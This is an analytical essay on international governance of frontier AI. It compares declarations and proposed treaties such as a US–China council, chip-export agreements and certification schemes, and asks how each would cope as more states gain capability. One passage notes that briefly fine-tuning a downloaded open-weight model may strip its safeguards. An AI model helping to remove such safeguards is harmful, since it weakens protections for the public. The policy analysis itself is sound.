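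Under the appeal's demands, companies would test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments would share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

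Unlike Pax Silica and WAICO, this institution would act based on what AI systems can do. But the appeal doesn't specify the thresholds, who would decide that a system had crossed one, or which states the institution would convene. If it convened only states with the capability, the first meeting might have one participant, whereas most participants in a meeting of all states would have no control over the system they were discussing.

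A warning at the first crossing could still be useful. Going by the recent lag of open-weight models, governments might have four to seven months to prepare before anyone could download a similar model. In that time they could repair software or agree not to publish certain weights, but they could hardly negotiate a treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He would rather enforce existing European law and laws against computer attacks, with prison or fines in the billions for offenders. That would reach American developers faster than a new institution could, but it would do less about a developer that sold nothing in Europe and had its own government's protection.

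The signatories are mostly capable users or suppliers, and judging by training compute, none hosts a developer near the frontier. Their appeal is a form of legitimacy pressure from states that would be affected by frontier AI but have little say over it. They ask for both control and benefits. A text published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes calls for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

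The list includes countries from both blocs. Kenya and South Africa are founders of WAICO, and at least seven of the countries, among them Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, belong to Pax Silica but not to WAICO. Kazakhstan has signed all three texts. It has also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, so within three months it endorsed both a preference for growth over strict regulation and a call for an institution that could verify standards. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, but a government that expected either to impose any burden on it would probably have taken longer to sign both.

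### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

The UN already runs a global dialogue on AI and an Independent International Scientific Panel, which released its first thematic brief on the day of the appeal. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He had also attended the WAICO signing, and in November he called for an international framework within a year. That is very fast for the UN, and he cannot make the leading states negotiate.

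The United States has rejected global governance of AI more than once. At the UN meeting in July it argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and in September it told the Security Council that it opposed a global regulator. Its opposition severely weakens the appeal of a universal institution, which could recruit every government that signed and still have no access to the companies that make the strongest closed models.

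Washington has accepted talks with Beijing. TNW reported in July that the two governments were preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump, and in September they agreed on a continuing dialogue. The dialogue is the nearest thing to a founding club, with two participants and no procedure for adding a third. It also resembles the collusion between the superpowers that Coe and Vaynman describe. But the superpowers were trying to stop other states from getting the bomb, while American and Chinese officials have mostly discussed incidents and testing practices. They have not asked any other state to accept a limit, so no state has had that reason to demand entry.

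Washington's talks with China run separately from Pax Silica, whose members coordinate supplies partly to depend less on China. If the talks led to limits on AI training, Washington would be negotiating with Beijing while organising other states against it in a separate forum.

### How little a signature costs

Pax Silica and WAICO have added members much faster than the older clubs ever did, which was possible because a new member has very little to negotiate. It does not have to open its data centres to foreigners or give up any training runs and, as far as published accounts show, it gains no veto over the other members.

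We therefore learn almost nothing about which states would accept binding duties. Suppose a fifth of all states would let foreign inspectors into their data centres. If every state signs a declaration that requires nothing of them, a fifth of the signatories would accept inspection, the same share as among all states. If the declaration requires enough to put off half of the unwilling states, the share rises to a third. Only a text that every unwilling state refused to sign would show which states are willing, and nobody has offered one.

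The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is a small step in that direction. Its ten signatories are the seven states that launched Pax Silica plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The text, printed in Tulsa Today, defines sensitive technologies as those whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Its definition of critical infrastructure includes ports, energy and communications networks. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

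Even this text requires little of its signatories. It supports cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government still decides what it will export. The signatories also did not fully agree on vocabulary. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some of them.

Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed. The rest may have found even these commitments too strict, which would fit the usual trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. But the ten signed at an event called the Founders Retreat, and Washington may not have invited the others. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had all joined by the end of June but did not sign in November. Whether they refused matters a good deal for a future agency, because the Netherlands controls the export of machines that no newcomer to chip-making can easily replace.

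## How proposed AI agencies would admit newcomers

Governments have not yet offered each other a text with binding limits on AI training, but researchers have written several. These proposals cover who would found an agency, what members would gain and what would happen to non-members, so we can check whether their clauses would still work as more states gained frontier AI capability. This check can't show how governments would behave, because none has had to apply the clauses.

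### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and submit those above 10^22 for approval. They would also put any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000) in a declared facility open to inspectors.

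An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues want as many states as possible to join the agreement but prefer a small Council, so that fewer governments have to agree to rule changes. They expect the Council might add states with "specific leverage over AI development". But none of the fifteen articles sets out how a state joins the agreement or gets a Council seat. The Council decides by consensus, so either founder could keep a third state off it indefinitely, as single members have done in the export control clubs.

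The Council could also amend the treaty without the consent of other members, who could only suggest changes. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical staff could change the training limit immediately for thirty days, after which the Council would have to confirm the change. Letting the Council amend the treaty alone would avoid the kind of ratification delay that has held up the enlargement of the IAEA's Board. It would also commit any joining state in advance to whatever limits the United States and China later agreed on.

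Inspections would be unequal too. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any training run between the two limits, whichever member hosted it. If Brazil suspected a secret data centre in the United States, it could ask for a special inspection, but the United States could block the request because the Council approves such inspections by consensus. The two founders would also use their own intelligence agencies to check on each other, which Brazil could not match.

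In return, members would mainly get the right to own AI chips in large numbers. The technical staff would normally approve sales of chips between members. For chip-making machines, the Council would first consider how likely the buyer was to divert them or leave the treaty. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to outsiders. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. This permission requirement may be the treaty's strongest economic threat, because with China as a member, outsiders would have few other places to buy these chips.

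Outsiders could also face sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or air strikes. Any member could take these measures against any state, including another member, if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as such an attempt under the definitions. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so an outsider that trained a similar model for ordinary commercial use could become a target.

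A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues intend this to prevent a state from joining, building up a chip industry and then quitting. But a government with no vote on the Council might decide not to join, because it could not keep its chips if it left over a change in the rules.

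### Certificates, chips and shares

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the EU agreed to form. Members of the chip agreement would refuse to export large numbers of the best AI chips to any state until the agency found it compliant.

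This is closer to an entry rule than anything in the treaty, because a government would know what it had to do to qualify. Belfield does not settle who would vote on the standards. He thinks China would probably stay outside, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then be the main outsider, whereas the treaty would make it a founder with a veto.

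Trager and colleagues (2023) propose an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, with trade rules to press uncertified ones. Belfield contrasts this with his own proposed agency, which would monitor individual companies and data centres, though he regards the difference as one of degree. He also points out that the organisations used as models for certification, such as the Financial Action Task Force and the civil aviation body, are not backed by a treaty comparable to the NPT.

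O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) resembles Belfield's plan in proposing that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) use Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build advanced AI. If such a project copied Intelsat's rules, a newcomer would buy a share and get votes with it.

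The table below gives a rough judgement of what would still work in each design as capability spread.

| Design | A third state can exceed the limit | Ten states can | Open weights already exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Works if the chip suppliers cooperate | Works only if all ten also restrict research | Can limit large modifications, but not small-scale use |
| Belfield's and O'Keefe's chip agreements | Work on states that import their chips | Work at the frontier, but not for older capabilities | Can limit very large-scale use |
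| Trager and colleagues' certification | Works if the state needs members' markets | Works if most large markets take part | Can keep out foreign AI services, but not downloads |
| MacAskill and Hadshar's shared project | Works if a share is cheaper than competing | Founders' shares shrink and rivals become likelier | A share is worth less |

### When a third state can exceed the limit

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped frontier development but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would reach today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years. But their proposed limit on training runs is 10^24 FLOP, well below the frontier. Almost any government could afford a run that large, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Several other states could therefore probably break it on the day the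 treaty took effect. The founders would need nearly every state with large chip clusters to join at about the same time, rather than starting with two members and adding others gradually.

The Council would need the chip suppliers first, above all Taiwan and the Netherlands. It would reward members with chips, but the supply would depend on governments that had no vote on the Council. The Dutch government could refuse to enforce the export rules until it got a vote. Taiwan could hardly sign an agreement alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its reactors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

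Belfield avoids much of this difficulty by regulating only the frontier. He sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and intends it to rise so that it affects only a few systems. By 2030, he writes, the largest training run could take about 10^29 FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Few states could attempt that without foreign chips, so withholding them would be effective against most newcomers. It would be less effective against China, which is building its own chip industry. Belfield answers that American controls already deny China the best chips, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to get those controls lifted.

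American allies would have some bargaining power. Belfield also discusses a joint AI project led by Washington, and imagines the allies building a rival project if Washington shut them out. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip supply, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubts they would, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence, but he thinks the possibility might win them better terms.

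### When ten states can

A larger number of capable outsiders would weaken most of the penalties. They could trade with each other, as in Barrett's model of trade bans. Threats of force would also become harder to believe, especially if some of the ten had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT. Under their treaty, members would promise not to retaliate for justified strikes on AI facilities, but outsiders would have made no such promise.

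If all ten states joined the Council, twelve governments would have vetoes, and any of them could stop the limit from falling as algorithms improved. If none joined, ten states capable of breaking the limit would be obeying rules on which they had no vote. As a middle course, the treaty allows the Council to invite selected members to its discussions and show them sensitive information. Ghana and Tunisia had a similar place at the IAEA in 1962, though neither could have built what the agency was trying to control.

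Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that a club could have trouble enlisting other countries later, and the treaty illustrates why. By the time another country joined, two governments would already have set the limit, chosen the approved training methods and decided who could buy chip-making machines, and both could send inspectors into the newcomer's data centres. Belfield expects a milder form of the same complaint. Critics of the NPT object that it divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Belfield thinks large chip buyers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent a similar division.

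Certification would probably be the best approach for an agency with many members. Each government would police its own companies, so the agency would have to assess each member's laws and how well officials applied them, instead of every large data centre. But the agency would have to trust those officials, and a government that wanted a secret training project would be unlikely to report itself.

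### Why the monitored clusters shrink

A limit on training compute holds back a capability only while that capability takes more compute to train than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues use one of the lowest published estimates of progress, in which the compute required falls to a third of its previous level every year. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks at the same rate.

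Suppose training a dangerous system in a reasonable time takes 10,000 H100s. If that requirement fell threefold a year, it would take 1,000 in about two years, 100 in about four, and 16, the treaty's cutoff for monitoring, in about six. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Scher's own median estimate of how fast followers catch up is 16x a year. At that rate, the cluster would shrink from 10,000 chips to 100 in twenty months.

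Clusters too small to need monitoring would also become a problem. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, which is why the treaty lets people keep that many. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a system that once took 10^24 FLOP would need a ninth as much, and the same chips could train it in under three months. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

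Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that makes training cheaper. Members would ban or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. If these restrictions cut the yearly gain in training efficiency from 3x to 1.5x, the number of chips needed would take eleven years to fall from 10,000 to 100, instead of four. But one discovery could still undo years of restraint. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress.

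Restricting research would require even wider membership than controlling chips. A state with no large data centre can still have good researchers, and the methods they publish will work on anybody's chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, and think governments could keep track of many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A government outside the treaty could also hire researchers who had lost their jobs because of it. Members could pay such researchers to do other work, as a programme set up in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

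Under this part of the treaty, each ordinary member would send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, though either founder could veto its decisions. Members would also have to let American and Chinese officials interview their researchers, and perhaps admit auditors from both countries to their most sensitive laboratories. A government that suspected either country of industrial espionage would find that very hard to accept.

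### When open weights already exceed the limit

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from using the open-weight models that already exceed their proposed treaty's limit. The treaty would instead cap further training of those models at 10^23 FLOP. Smaller changes would remain legal. Someone with 16 H100s could train a downloaded model for a week without having to report it, and a week of such training may be enough to remove the model's safeguards.

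They accepted this gap because they did not think the models of August 2025 could help much in building superintelligence. If a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, they write, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would take much more intrusive inspections. An agency concerned with hacking may already be in this position, since anyone can download GLM-5.3, which can write working attacks.

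Chip controls would keep some value even then. One person can run a few copies of a downloaded model, but running a hundred thousand copies takes a large data centre, which inspectors could find. Belfield points out that states need advanced chips for large-scale use of AI as well as for frontier training. Members could therefore limit how much work an outsider got from a model. That limit would matter if the outsider wanted to automate its AI research, but much less if it needed only one successful attack.

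### Whether an IAEA-like body can work for software

Belfield argues that an "IAEA for AI" could monitor large training runs much as inspectors monitor uranium enrichment, because training takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. He is replying to critics who say the spread of AI makes inspection hopeless, since people can copy software and inspectors can't count the copies as they count fuel rods. He accepts that this may be true of a finished model. He adds that the goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

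This is a good reply for a frontier agency but a weaker one for a threshold agency, and Belfield more or less acknowledges why. He writes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres. Better algorithms do reduce that need for any fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms and start early, before anyone has trained a dangerous model and while large clusters are still easy to find. They admit that their plan could become inadequate if governments wait.

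The critics also argue that governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on that of nuclear weapons, and that the IAEA has failed. On the first point, Belfield thinks independent tests of new models will show how dangerous they are. He defends the IAEA by noting that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it and that its inspections are now extensive. But states joined when the agency required little of them. By his account, the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for full inspections. If the compute needed for a fixed capability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall more than a million-fold in that time.

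### Which inducements would last

The proposals rely heavily on chips to attract members. Belfield argues that states can't usefully stockpile them, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. This holds for a state that wants to compete at the frontier, but a state that wants only a fixed level of capability can keep using its old chips. Access to the members' best models also becomes less attractive as open-weight models catch up.

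Hardware controls might make chips a more lasting incentive. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed digital certificate. Scher and colleagues suggest making new chips that run only while several governments approve. Members could then disable chips after delivery, as a cloud provider can cut off a customer. But Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the most secure versions were two to five years away. A state that feared losing its chips would also have more reason to make its own.

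As AI capability spreads, a vote on an agency's rules should keep its value better than a vote in a joint project like the one MacAskill and Hadshar suggest. A state that can train its own models still can't set limits for its rivals, and it will have more rivals to worry about. Its vote would carry less influence if the agency grew from three voters to twelve, though a veto would not weaken in the same way. A vote in a joint project matters only while the project's models are better than those a state can build or download.

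Promises of security may even become more attractive, because a state whose neighbour had just acquired a dangerous AI capability might want a promise of defence more than chips. In Verdier's data, states outside Latin America tended to ratify the NPT sooner if a superpower had promised to defend them. Scher and colleagues mention security as a possible benefit of membership, but their treaty contains no promise to defend anybody. It comes closest by assuring members who obey the rules that other members won't attack them for owning chips.

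With ten capable states, shared evaluation would also become more useful, because each would want to know what the other nine were building. Under the treaty, the technical staff would pass everything they learned to the United States and China, while other members might get only a summary of test results. Belfield expects the safety institutes in his network to share data and test models together. Ho and colleagues suggest that a joint body could give experts early access to advanced models so they could study coming threats and fix vulnerable software. They think this would help most when many developers could train dangerous models, but warn that a model good enough for the work could itself be dangerous if it leaked.

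The founders in Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore mostly offer newcomers chips, which lose value as capability spreads, while keeping the votes and most of the information for themselves. They would give up fairly little by sharing more test results with every member, but much more by giving a third state a Council seat, because the consensus rule would let that state veto any later tightening of the limits, even one aimed at its own developers.
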